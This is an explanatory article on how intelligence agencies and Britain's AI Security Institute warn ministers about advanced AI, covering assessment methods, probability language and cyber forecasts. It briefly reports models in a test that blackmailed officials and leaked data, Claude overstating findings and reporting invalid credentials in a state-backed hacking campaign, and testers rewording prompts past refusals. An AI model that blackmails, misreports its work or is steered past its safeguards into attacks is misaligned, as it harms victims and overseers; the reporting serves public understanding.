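# Intelligence agencies' warnings to ministers about advanced AI

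## Intelligence agencies, ministers and advanced AI

Intelligence agencies are state bodies that collect or assess secret information about threats, such as hostile states, terrorists and criminals, to inform government decisions. Their most senior readers are ministers, the politicians who head or help to run government departments. The term here also includes prime ministers, presidents and US cabinet secretaries. Since about 2023, the agencies have regularly given advice on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Much of this advice concerns what people may do with AI, such as breaking into computer networks or designing weapons. A newer part concerns AI systems that people might become unable to control.

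### Kinds of agency

A domestic security service looks for threats inside its own country, such as foreign spies and terrorist plots. Britain's is MI5, formally the Security Service. A foreign intelligence service gathers secrets abroad, largely by recruiting people who have access to them. Britain's is MI6, also called the Secret Intelligence Service. Signals intelligence agencies intercept communications and other electronic data. They often run national cyber defence too, because breaking into networks and protecting them take similar skills. In Britain, GCHQ does both, and runs cyber defence through its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Some governments also have a central assessment staff, which collects little or no intelligence itself. Its analysts combine the other agencies' reports with diplomatic telegrams and public sources to write a single judgement for ministers. Britain's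 is the Joint Intelligence Organisation in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

New Zealand has published an unusually plain account of how its intelligence agencies collect information. Officials wrote GCSB and NZSIS's *Briefing to the Incoming Minister 2026* (2026) for Chris Penk when he became the minister responsible for the country's two agencies, and later released it with the sensitive passages removed. The New Zealand Security Intelligence Service (NZSIS), which had 382 full-time-equivalent staff at the end of 2025, uses physical surveillance, tracking and listening devices, interception and human sources, who range from covert agents to private individuals with something to report. The Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), which had 583, handles signals intelligence and cyber security. A human source may supply the detail the GCSB needs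 to get into a target's communications, and an intercept may in turn point the NZSIS towards a person. The NZSIS has traditionally been mainly a domestic service but also does foreign intelligence work, so the British division of labour is only a rough guide to other countries.

Both New Zealand agencies draw on the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The partnership gives a small country access to far more intelligence than it could collect alone. But because the members share intelligence, agreement among them can be weaker evidence than it looks. Similar warnings from Ottawa, London and Canberra may all be based on the same original report.

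### Who informs and who decides

In all the Five Eyes countries, the rule is that intelligence agencies inform ministers, who then decide, and agencies describe their own work in these terms. The GCSB and NZSIS tell their minister that the GCSB's task is to collect intelligence, turn it into reports and get these to the right departments "to inform policy advice, operations and enforcement". When the NZSIS finds something of concern, it can pass the matter to the police, the customs service or the immigration authorities, who then act under their own powers. The chief of MI6, Blaise Metreweli (2026), describes the work as "finding and speaking the truth, even when that may be difficult to hear" in *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*.

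The rule exists partly because ministers, unlike heads of agencies, answer to parliaments and voters. Ministers also have to weigh matters outside an intelligence officer's brief, such as economic growth, public spending and relations with the countries where the AI companies are based. And an agency with its own policy to defend would have a motive to select facts that favour that policy. A minister can therefore believe every word of a warning about AI and still legitimately decide to do nothing. Whether a warning was accurate is a separate question from whether the government responded well to it.

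In practice, agencies do more than inform ministers. Those that defend networks act every day without asking a minister about each case; the GCSB, for instance, gives internet providers information that lets them detect and disrupt malicious software. Heads of agencies now also speak in public, and sometimes come close to recommending policy. Metreweli urged AI developers to open their laboratories and technologies to testing, according to the Associated Press' *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026).

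In Britain, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, are mainly responsible for decisions on AI. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London, Narayan (2026) said that Burnham had given the AI post a seat at the cabinet table.

### The AI Security Institute

The British prime minister also takes advice on AI from the AI Security Institute, which is easy to mistake for an intelligence agency. On 30 November 2026 Burnham read a committee of MPs parts of a letter from the institute, and one of the MPs published the transcript (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The institute's directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The passages sounded much like secret advice on a threat, but the institute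 had reached its view by different means from an intelligence agency, and Burnham could publish the whole letter that afternoon.

According to a House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026, Rishi Sunak's government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the next government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025 to stress risks "with security implications". The UK government's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, described it as the first state-backed organisation focused on advanced AI safety for the public interest, tasked with examining and testing new types of AI to establish what each model can do. The institute began in the science department, and the government now lists it as part of the Cabinet Office.

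The AI Security Institute's roughly 100 employees come from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. A tester may ask a model for help that its developer has trained it to refuse, try wordings that get round the refusal, or give it a practice network to attack, and then record how far it gets. The institute has obtained instructions for making chemical and biological weapons this way, and has found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, The Star reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It tests some models before their public release, and in December 2024 it published a pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's o1.

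None of this involves recruiting agents or intercepting messages. The institute may see a company's unreleased product, but it does so with the company's agreement. This difference makes its advice easier for others to check. Another laboratory with access to the same model can repeat a test and dispute the result, whereas only a small circle of people can check what a source in a foreign ministry told an MI6 officer. Testing can show that a model is able to help with a cyberattack, but not who intends to carry one out, whether they have the model, or what else they would need. Ministers depend on the intelligence agencies for that information.

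The two kinds of adviser still work closely together. The institute employs former intelligence staff. It is also working with the NCSC on how the state should respond to incidents involving AI agents (systems that carry out complex tasks with little human supervision), according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the prime minister's adviser on AI and the institute's chief technology officer, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Few intelligence analysts can have had such access to the prime minister. The institute is therefore independent of the intelligence agencies in its methods, but less so in its staff and its place in government.

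### Frontier AI, misuse and loss of control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry. The models that count as frontier AI change as more capable ones are released. The UK government's 2023 *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* used OpenAI's GPT-4 as its example, which newer models have since overtaken.

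The same paper describes how companies make such models. In the first phase, pre-training, the company runs the model over millions or billions of text documents, and the model repeatedly predicts the next word. Its predictions are random at first, but each error leads to a small adjustment, and over time the predictions become very good. In the second phase, fine-tuning, the company trains the model further on selected material to make it more useful and to discourage harmful answers. Engineers don't write the model's abilities in by hand, so even the company has to test the model to find out what it can do. British officials conceded in 2023 that the models' capabilities "may be greater than we have been able to assess". This makes the threat from AI hard to forecast, even for people with access to secret information.

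Governments sort the dangers of frontier AI into two groups. *Misuse* covers harm that people deliberately cause with AI, for example when a criminal has a model write malicious software or a terrorist asks one how to culture a pathogen. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer reliably oversee, correct or stop an AI system. The division goes back at least to the Bletchley declaration, which governments signed at the British AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and which names both "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control". The then technology secretary, Peter Kyle, made the same distinction in a 2025 letter to Parliament about the institute, asking members to consider risks that come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious actors.

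The House of Lords Library, following the International AI Safety Report of 2025, distinguishes between passive and active loss of control. In the passive form, people stop exercising oversight. The system's decisions may be too fast or too opaque to follow, staff may trust it too much, or a firm may automate further than is prudent because its competitors are doing so. In the active form, an AI system works against human control, for example by concealing what it is doing. The usual explanation is misalignment, which is behaviour that conflicts with what people intended. The Library cites an experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues in which models with harmless business goals, placed in a fictional company, blackmailed officials and leaked sensitive information. The institute's letter to Burnham described "significant limitations" in developers' methods for preventing such behaviour and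 found no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The two groups can overlap. Somebody might deliberately build a system that is hard to control, either to hurt others or to protect the system from interference, and this misuse would result in loss of control. Most cases are easier to place, and the distinction is useful because the two groups involve different evidence and need different remedies.

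Misuse involves a person or group whose plans leave traces that an agency can steal, overhear or buy. When an AI system slips out of control, there are no conspirators to infiltrate. The evidence for that danger comes mostly from laboratories, tests and incidents, where MI5 or MI6 has no obvious advantage over a good university department. A state can use arrests, sanctions and limits on model access against misusers, but to prevent loss of control it has to deal with the developer, often a law-abiding company in a friendly country. In October 2026, according to the version published by the Cabinet Office, Narayan told such companies that they should not release a system if they cannot adequately control the risks.

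### From 2016 to December 2026

Intelligence agencies were writing about AI well before 2023. In 2016, officials of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) drafted a top-secret discussion paper on "mega trends" for their director, Michel Coulombe, to use at a November meeting of the deputy ministers' committee on national security. Deputy ministers in Canada are senior civil servants, one level below the politicians. The Canadian Press, a news agency, later obtained the paper under the Access to Information Act, and Global News published its account as *Top-secret CSIS document explores ‘mega trends’*.

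The officials looked five to 15 years ahead and considered AI alongside blockchain, encryption, quantum technologies and the rise of the millennial generation. They expected AI, robotics, nanotechnology and biotechnology to bring forward "new actors", among them state-run laboratories, corporate investors, hobbyists, terrorists and organised criminals, all competing to exploit the technology. The risks they named included greater exposure to cyberattack, help for foreign weapons programmes and unemployment. Nearly all of these risks concern misuse or economics. In Global News's account, the closest the officials came to discussing loss of control was a passing reference to "AI complications" and legal liability. Their main advice was that policy-makers should work out how much they really knew about these technologies.

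The main dates since then are these:

- November 2016: CSIS included AI among the "mega trends" in its paper for Canada's deputy ministers.
- November 2023: Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and launched the AI Safety Institute.
- January 2024: The NCSC published an assessment of how AI would affect cyberattacks over the following two years.
- February 2025: The British government renamed its testing body the AI Security Institute.
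- May 2025: The NCSC issued a second cyber assessment, which looked ahead to 2027.
- 16 October 2025: Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, included AI systems that may evade human control among potential future risks in his annual threat update.
- 12 October 2026: Narayan announced work to prepare Britain for serious incidents involving autonomous AI agents.
- 30 November 2026: Burnham published the institute's letter and called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).
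- 5 December 2026: Metreweli told the Doha Forum that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors with little or no human involvement, was "imminent".

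## How a warning is written and reaches a minister

A warning about AI usually starts with a list of subjects that ministers have approved. New Zealand publishes its list, the National Security Intelligence Priorities, which its cabinet approved in June 2023. The GCSB and NZSIS set out the list for Penk. It has 14 entries in alphabetical order, and the second is "Emerging, critical and sensitive technology". AI has no entry of its own, and an analyst could equally write about it under malicious cyber activity, disinformation or terrorism.

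The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) advises ministers on the list, according to its *Briefing to the Incoming Minister for National Security and Intelligence*, which officials wrote in late 2023 for the new prime minister, Christopher Luxon. Officials therefore help decide what ministers will ask them about. This is hard to avoid with a new technology, because a minister can't request reports on a danger nobody has mentioned. British analysts normally write an assessment to answer a question from a "customer", the agencies' word for a reader in government, but they may occasionally write one without being asked, especially to give early warning. This rule is in the *Common Analytical Standards* issued by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA, 2025), who oversees the standards of more than 1,700 British analysts.

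Collection comes next, though secret intelligence may be the smaller part of what analysts use. The Joint Intelligence Organisation says it sometimes uses secret intelligence and often uses open sources such as the media and think tanks. Its analysts also consult academics and private companies. The open share is probably larger than usual for AI, because much of the evidence comes from tests of commercial models.

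### Assessment and challenge

Before reports can become a warning, someone has to work out what they mean for the reader, which the Joint Intelligence Organisation calls adding the "so what?". *The Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*, a UK government document, lists understanding the customer's decision as the first skill, ahead of gathering information.

If an intercept shows members of a criminal gang discussing an AI model, the analyst has to ask whether the gang has the model or only wants it, whether it would work for their purpose, and what else could explain the conversation. Under PHIA's standards, analysts must separate judgements based on information from those based on assumptions. They should also test rival hypotheses, particularly when they are forecasting or when an improbable event would do great damage, and both conditions apply to much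 writing about frontier AI.

The standards also require a judgement that events could prove wrong, with a hypothesis, a probability in words and a time frame. "AI could transform the threat" would fail, because nothing that happens could contradict it. "Criminals are likely to use AI agents in most ransomware attacks by the end of 2028" would pass, whether or not it came true. (Both sentences are invented.)

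Other officials then look for flaws in the draft. The Iraq Inquiry, the official investigation into Britain's part in the 2003 war, described how experts from the departments and agencies met at the time in Current Intelligence Groups to challenge what the central assessment staff had written. If a draft gets through this stage, it goes to the Joint Intelligence Committee, where senior representatives from across government review and endorse it. Analysts should tell the customer about any significant disagreement between organisations and explain any change from their previous judgement.

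This gives a minister one agreed text instead of several competing ones. But people who have read the same reports can make the same mistake. In 2002 the committee judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but searches after the invasion found no stockpiles.

### The probability yardstick

British analysts use a fixed vocabulary for probability. Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, developed a common scale in the early 2000s, according to the UK government, and analysts across government now use an updated form. The current ranges, all approximate, are in PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025):

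| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | more than 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

PHIA prefers words to single figures because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 per cent would look more precise than it is. The gaps between the ranges also help avoid false precision, because an analyst has to choose one range and can't place a judgement between two. The scale is also meant to stop analysts from writing that something "might" happen without indicating how probable they think it is.

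Readers who don't know the scale can misunderstand its terms. "Realistic possibility" can sound like "not very likely", but to a British official it means a 40 to 50 per cent chance. New Zealand's agencies used the same phrase in GCSB and NZSIS's *Briefing to the Incoming Minister 2023* (2023) to explain a terrorism threat level of "Low". Few people would call the chance a British official would have read there low. New Zealand has since reworded its levels, partly to match the language of its Five Eyes partners.

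Analysts rate their confidence in key judgements as high, moderate or low, separately from the probability they assign. The confidence rating reflects how solid the grounds for the estimate are, and depends on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. An analyst can therefore call an event highly likely with low confidence. The NCSC used the probability yardstick in its 2025 assessment when it judged that AI would "almost certainly" continue to make parts of cyber intrusion more effective. That forecast extends an existing trend. When a forecast is about models that don't exist yet, the changeability of the subject is often reason enough for lower confidence. A minister who hears the probability without the confidence rating can't tell how easily the next model release might overturn the judgement.

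### When two likely events are unlikely together

Many warnings about AI depend on several things all being true. For example, analysts might tell a minister that a criminal gang is likely to obtain a certain AI model within a year, and that the model is likely to be able to break into hospital networks. The minister may conclude that the gang will probably soon be able to attack hospitals this way.

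Put each judgement at 65 per cent, the middle of the "likely" range. If the two are independent, meaning that the truth of one has no bearing on the probability of the other, the chance of both is the product:

0.65 × 0.65 = 0.4225, or about 42 per cent.

On the yardstick, that is a realistic possibility, but less likely than not. If both judgements are at the bottom of the range, the combined probability is 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30 per cent, which counts as unlikely. If the two are equally likely, each must be above roughly 71 per cent for the combination to be more likely than not. With a third condition, such as the gang wanting to attack hospitals at all, and all three at 65 per cent, the combined probability would be 27 per cent.

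The 42 per cent figure assumes that the two judgements are independent, which may well be false here. In general, the chance that A and B are both true is the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B *given* A. If the gang is pursuing this model because it is good at breaking into networks, then a model the gang succeeds in obtaining is more likely to have that capability, and the true figure is above 42 per cent. If developers guard their most dangerous models best, the true figure is lower. Depending on how the two judgements are related, a pair of 65 per cent judgements can have a joint probability anywhere between 30 and 65 per cent. The analyst may know which case applies, but a minister who has only the two sentences does not.

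A minister can just as easily make the reverse mistake, dismissing each "unlikely" danger on a list in turn and overlooking the chance that at least one will happen. If either of two independent events would be enough to cause serious harm, and each has a 30 per cent chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.7 × 0.7), or 51 per cent.

### Delivery

In Britain, members of the Joint Intelligence Committee have had to alert their own ministers to assessments that seem to need action. The committee's chair, who also heads the Joint Intelligence Organisation, is personally responsible for making sure the committee's warning role works, and has direct access to the prime minister. An assessment should include key judgements or an executive summary so that a busy reader can grasp the main points quickly.

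The New Zealand papers describe the routine in more detail. The prime minister gets a weekly written intelligence brief. Within weeks of taking office, a new prime minister also gets a classified oral briefing on the security problems likely to come up in the first few months. The National Assessments Bureau, part of the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, sends longer strategic assessments to the prime minister and senior ministers. A cabinet committee chaired by the prime minister considers papers on national security, and there a warning can become a costed proposal with a minister responsible for it.

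Penk, the minister responsible for the two agencies, regularly meets their directors-general, who bring specialists when needed. These meetings also cover cabinet business, media issues, the health of the agencies and applications for warrants, so only part of the time is available for AI. The agencies place an experienced officer in the minister's office as private secretary, who can answer questions between meetings. They also brief the leader of the opposition on most of what they tell the prime minister, so if the government changes, the new prime minister may already know about a warning.

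Governments occasionally publish what their agencies have told them, or a version of it. Shortly before the Bletchley summit of 2023, Sunak announced three papers on AI, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. One of them, *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025*, drew on intelligence assessments, research and open sources. In it, UK officials judged that by 2025 generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones. Publication can come too late to inform a debate, as when a Canadian intelligence brief on AI from 2021 became public long after officials wrote it.

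### What New Zealand told its new minister

The briefing that the GCSB and NZSIS wrote for Penk is a rare chance to see how AI appears in a document meant for a minister. The original was top secret. According to NZSIS's *Information releases*, the 33-page edited version came out on 17 June 2026.

The released text mentions AI in one sentence, at the end of paragraph 88, in the introduction to the chapter on threats. It follows remarks on spies, hackers who avoid identification and extremists who use encrypted messaging. Officials wrote that AI is becoming more accessible and easier to use, and that it can help those who threaten New Zealand and "widen the scope and scale of their harmful activities". They gave no example, probability or date. On the next page they added, without mentioning AI, that hostile states and others were exploiting rapid technological change.

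The rest of the chapter has headings for competition between states, foreign interference and espionage, violent extremism and terrorism, cyber security, and the Pacific, but none for AI. The released text describes AI as making familiar threats worse and does not mention AI systems that escape human control. The sentence on AI is too vague to count as a judgement under PHIA's standards, but those are British rules for assessments, and this was an introduction for a newcomer. The agencies promised Penk further briefings.

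Officials redacted much of the document, including all of paragraphs 91 to 98, which begin three paragraphs after the sentence on AI. They also removed long passages on cyber threats, the Pacific and forthcoming warrants, and details of how often they meet the minister. They relied mainly on section 6(a) of the Official Information Act, which protects security, defence and international relations. Other grounds covered information received in confidence and the frank exchange of opinions. The eight missing paragraphs could be about AI, but they could as easily be about Iran, the subject of paragraph 90.

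The 2023 briefing has almost the same paragraph about spies, hackers and encrypted messaging, but without the sentence on AI. The agencies mentioned AI elsewhere in 2023, as a technology that government departments were adopting and on which two ministries were still developing policy. By 2026 they had added it to their description of the threat. In the released text, this is a real but small change, given how much the technology had advanced in two and a half years.

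NZSIS has told the public more about AI than the readable parts of Penk's briefing do. The 2025 edition of *New Zealand's Security Threat Environment*, an annual NZSIS report for general readers, said that recent advances in AI had had "a particularly outsized impact" on the threats the service saw. The 2026 edition, published two months after the release of Penk's briefing, gave generative AI most of a page. A security service would be unlikely to tell its own minister less than it tells the public, so Penk probably learned the rest from the blacked-out passages or from other briefings.

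### The briefings New Zealand would not release

In March 2024 a member of the public asked DPMC for reports and briefings on what AI meant for counter-terrorism and national security. After discussion, the requester narrowed this to the previous five years, and mainly to written advice for the prime minister or the national security minister. DPMC replied on 16 May in *Official Information Act request relating to security briefings related to AI* (2024). It had found one relevant document and withheld all of it on security grounds. It had also found "some briefings" to the prime minister from its Policy Advisory Group, and withheld every one, citing security and the confidentiality that ministers need to do their jobs.

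The material they released included a fragment of a briefing about international work on algorithms and terrorism, and draft remarks for the prime minister to deliver at an American technology summit in July 2021. The remarks dealt partly with whether machine learning helps to lead people towards violence.

The refusal shows that New Zealand's prime minister had received more than one piece of written advice on AI and security by early 2024. It doesn't show how alarming the advice was, because the refusal was automatic. Officials had already used the same wording about the Policy Advisory Group's briefings when they answered an earlier request that touched on AI (DPMC 2023). Later in 2024 they refused to release even the titles of the group's advice for a single month, because titles reflect content (DPMC, *Official Information Act request for titles of advice*).

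DPMC has since begun to publish the titles of many of its briefings, starting with those of May and June 2025. The lists for April to July 2026 contain 68 titles, and only one, "Progress on DPMC's AI Adoption", mentions AI. That memo, which DPMC (2026) later released in part, is about the department's own "muscular adoption" of the technology.

The 68 listed titles don't establish whether anyone warned Luxon about AI that winter. Seventeen of them are just "Prime Minister's weekly brief" and a date. DPMC had explained in *Official Information Act request relating to Weekly reports* that this is an intelligence brief, which it withholds in full. Any of the 17 could have covered AI. The department also leaves some titles off the lists, and the lists would not include anything the GCSB or NZSIS told the prime minister directly.

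### What outsiders can infer

It is easier to show from public evidence that a secret warning existed than that none did. When the head of an agency says something in a speech, ministers have probably heard at least as much. But the speech is a poor guide to the strength of the private judgement. Metreweli called recursive self-improvement "imminent", a word that is not on the yardstick. Listeners in Doha could not tell what probability or confidence her analysts would attach to that claim, or whether the Joint Intelligence Committee had endorsed a paper on the subject.

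Public reports also have purposes besides informing people about threats. When NZSIS (2026) announced its latest edition, it invited readers to apply for jobs. In the foreword, the director-general describes the cases as real but only a small proportion of the harmful activity the service sees through classified intelligence. Because the service chose the cases, outsiders cannot use them to work out how common AI-assisted threats are.

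Released files are useful because officials wrote them for a minister, with no wider audience in mind, but other officials later decided what to remove. The NZSIS says it withholds material that reveals too much about "what we know and what we can do". That would cover a paragraph admitting that the agencies knew very little, as well as the frightening material people tend to imagine has been blacked out. Comparing successive versions of the same document, such as the briefings of 2023 and 2026, partly solves this problem, though a new sentence shows only that officials thought the subject worth adding.

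### Where the process breaks down

The assessment process may have too little evidence to work with. In their 2023 paper, UK government officials explained that the security implications of AI were hard to assess because progress was fast, the models had a broad range of abilities and there was no agreed way to measure them. The officials sensibly looked no further than 2025, but a minister deciding whether to build a new laboratory or pass a law needs to look further ahead. Beyond 2025, analysts must either stop or rely on assumptions, and the committee stage can't supply evidence that nobody has. If ten departments then agree on a guess, it may look more certain than it is.

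Ministers also have limited time to read warnings. After the reshuffle of 7 April, Penk was responsible for defence, building and construction, veterans and space as well as the two intelligence agencies (DPMC, 2026). Luxon's papers in the following months dealt with honours, fuel supplies, forestry and a fisheries permit. A minister with so many other matters to handle may read only the key judgements. Ministers also need some technical knowledge to question a warning that rests on a test of an AI model. They have to know enough to ask whether the test resembled a real attack and how much the testers helped the model. Otherwise, they can only accept the whole assessment on trust or ignore it.

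Hedges tend to disappear as people pass a warning on. A private secretary who has two minutes with the minister may turn "likely, with low confidence" into "they think it's coming". Something similar happened in public in June 2026, when the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies issued a joint warning about frontier AI. They said that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years", which is about how often organisations should revise their plans and gives no date for an attack. Computer Weekly quoted that sentence under the headline *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). Euronews' *AI cyber threat 'months, not years' away, intelligence agencies warn* (2026) also applied the phrase to the arrival of the threat, and left out "may".

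## Forecasts of AI-enabled cyberattack and how they have fared

Agencies have published more about cyberattack than about any other danger from AI, and some of their forecasts are now old enough to check against events. The NCSC's are the most useful, because its analysts attach yardstick terms for probability to most of their judgements. Its first such assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, was published on 24 January 2024 and covered the next two years. The second, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, followed on 7 May 2025. Pat McFadden, then a senior cabinet minister, presented it at an NCSC conference and said that the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", Tech Monitor reported. The published text is therefore probably close to what ministers had read in private.

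In autumn 2026 the NCSC published a third assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028. The agency's annual review of 3 November also gave judgements for that period. The 2026 entries below are from the review, as Constantin (2026) reported it in *NCSC annual review* and the NCSC summarised it in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026).

| Published | Judgement | Probability word | Period |
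|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI will increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks | Almost certain | Two years |
| January 2024 | Attackers will achieve the more advanced uses of AI | Unlikely | Before 2025 |
| January 2024 | Easier access for novices will add to the global ransomware threat | Likely | Two years |
| May 2025 | AI will make parts of intrusion more effective, so that attacks become more frequent and intense | Almost certain | To 2027 |
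| May 2025 | A divide will open between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and many that do not | Almost certain | To 2027 |
| May 2025 | Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag or stay the same | Realistic possibility | By 2027 |
| May 2025 | More states and groups will gain AI-enabled means of intrusion | Highly likely | To 2027 |
| May 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks will emerge | Unlikely | To 2027 |
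| Autumn 2026 | Attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure | Highly likely | By 2028 |
| Autumn 2026 | China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations for geopolitical ends | Highly likely | By 2028 |
| Autumn 2026 | AI will fundamentally change what hostile actors want to achieve | Unlikely | No separate date |

(Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's data until it pays.)

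Between 2024 and 2026 the analysts' main worry moved from deception to software flaws, and then to infrastructure. In 2024 they graded the help, or "uplift", that AI would give three classes of attacker at each stage of an attack. Hackers with few skills would get a significant uplift in tricking people, though from a low base, and none in moving between machines inside a network. Even the best-equipped states would get only a minimal uplift at that later stage. By 2025 the analysts thought the most significant development would highly likely be AI that helps people find and exploit software flaws. In 2026 they forecast a particular kind of attack on infrastructure by a stated year.

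In their 2024 forecast, NCSC analysts assumed that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", such as a system that surpasses people in most intellectual tasks, and said that one could change the threat considerably. No such breakthrough occurred in the two years the forecast covered. But in late 2024 companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and models' hacking skills grew quickly from then on. The 2025 assessment omits the assumption and instead states that "Technical surprise is likely".

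### How AI helps attackers

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program's code or settings that lets an outsider do something its makers never intended. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Attackers prize "zero-days", vulnerabilities for which no fix exists, because even careful targets are exposed. Experts have traditionally found them by carefully reading a lot of code, and an AI model can read far more code than any expert. NCSC analysts expected this ability to help mainly skilled attackers who could adapt a model for the task or build their own.

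Most attackers don't need a zero-day, because so many organisations are slow to fix flaws that are already public. When a company issues a security update, attackers learn that machines without it are vulnerable, and the owners have to install it before somebody writes an exploit. According to the NCSC, the time between disclosure and exploitation had shrunk to days by 2025, and AI would almost certainly shorten it further. Operators of old industrial equipment are badly placed to keep up. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, gave a lecture in June 2026 at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, he said that by 2028 attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in this equipment at scale across critical infrastructure.

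In 2024 the NCSC stressed that AI would help attackers deceive people more effectively. Phishing messages try to trick people into giving up a password or installing malicious software, and many people had learned to spot them by their spelling mistakes and odd grammar. A language model removes these clues and can keep up a convincing exchange with the victim. It can also summarise large numbers of stolen files, so the thief can find the valuable ones without reading them all.

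Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own systems and detect intruders, so it need not favour attackers overall. The NCSC worries that access to these defences will be uneven. In 2025 its analysts saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for cyber defence by 2027, so they expected the divide listed in the table. A bank with a large security team may become safer while one of its small suppliers becomes an easier way in. The organisations that adopt AI fastest also add new software for attackers to exploit, and the analysts worried that developers would rush products to market before securing them.

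None of these mechanisms requires a new kind of attack. In November 2026, Horne predicted a sharp rise in incidents, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could now exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a vast scale (quoted in The Straits Times, *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, 2026).

### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

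In November 2025, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which described the first public case to come close to the NCSC's more serious forecasts. Two months earlier, its staff had detected a group using Claude to break into organisations' networks. They judged with high confidence that the Chinese state was sponsoring the group. It targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few. The operators had deceived Claude about who they were and what the work was for.

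Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Human operators chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from exploring a network to attacking it. Claude worked much faster than a human team could. It also overstated its findings and sometimes reported login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

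This agrees well with the assessment that the NCSC had published six months before. Its analysts had expected skilled attackers to automate parts of an attack while remaining "in the loop", as the group did. The 2024 assessment was less accurate. The campaign took place within its two-year window, and AI did much of the work of moving through victims' networks, the stage at which the analysts had expected minimal uplift even for the most capable states. However, a state's hackers could probably have done the same things unaided, so AI may have saved them labour without adding to their skill. Saving labour can let a team attack more organisations at once, and the same analysts had forecast a rise in the volume of attacks.

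Outsiders cannot check most of Anthropic's account. Only the company could see what the operators asked its model to do, and it did not name the victims or publish the technical traces that security firms usually share so that others can look for the same intruder. It also had an interest in appearing to make powerful models and police them well. The passage about Claude's invented results makes the account somewhat more credible, since a company that only wanted to advertise would have left it out.

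### The Mythos tests

Tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI) give better evidence of what a model can do without a skilled human operator. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking skills. It gave the model to selected organisations to help them secure their software. AISI tested the model in two ways, described in its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

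In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to find a weakness in a practice system and use it to retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025, no model could complete any exercise that the institute rates as expert level. A year later, Mythos succeeded at that level 73 per cent of the time. But each exercise covers a narrow skill, and a real intruder has to combine many skills over hours or weeks.

For that reason, the institute also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with several machines. On the range named "The Last Ones", the model starts with access to a corporate network and has to reach a protected database and steal the data. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the exercise as 32 steps in nine groups. The institute estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments a model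 reads and writes.

Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems that come first, so the result is little evidence of how well it can attack such equipment.

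Within weeks OpenAI had nearly caught up with Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished "The Last Ones" in two of ten attempts, though the institute later gave the figure as three. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the institute then received a newer version of Mythos, which finished the same range in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten.

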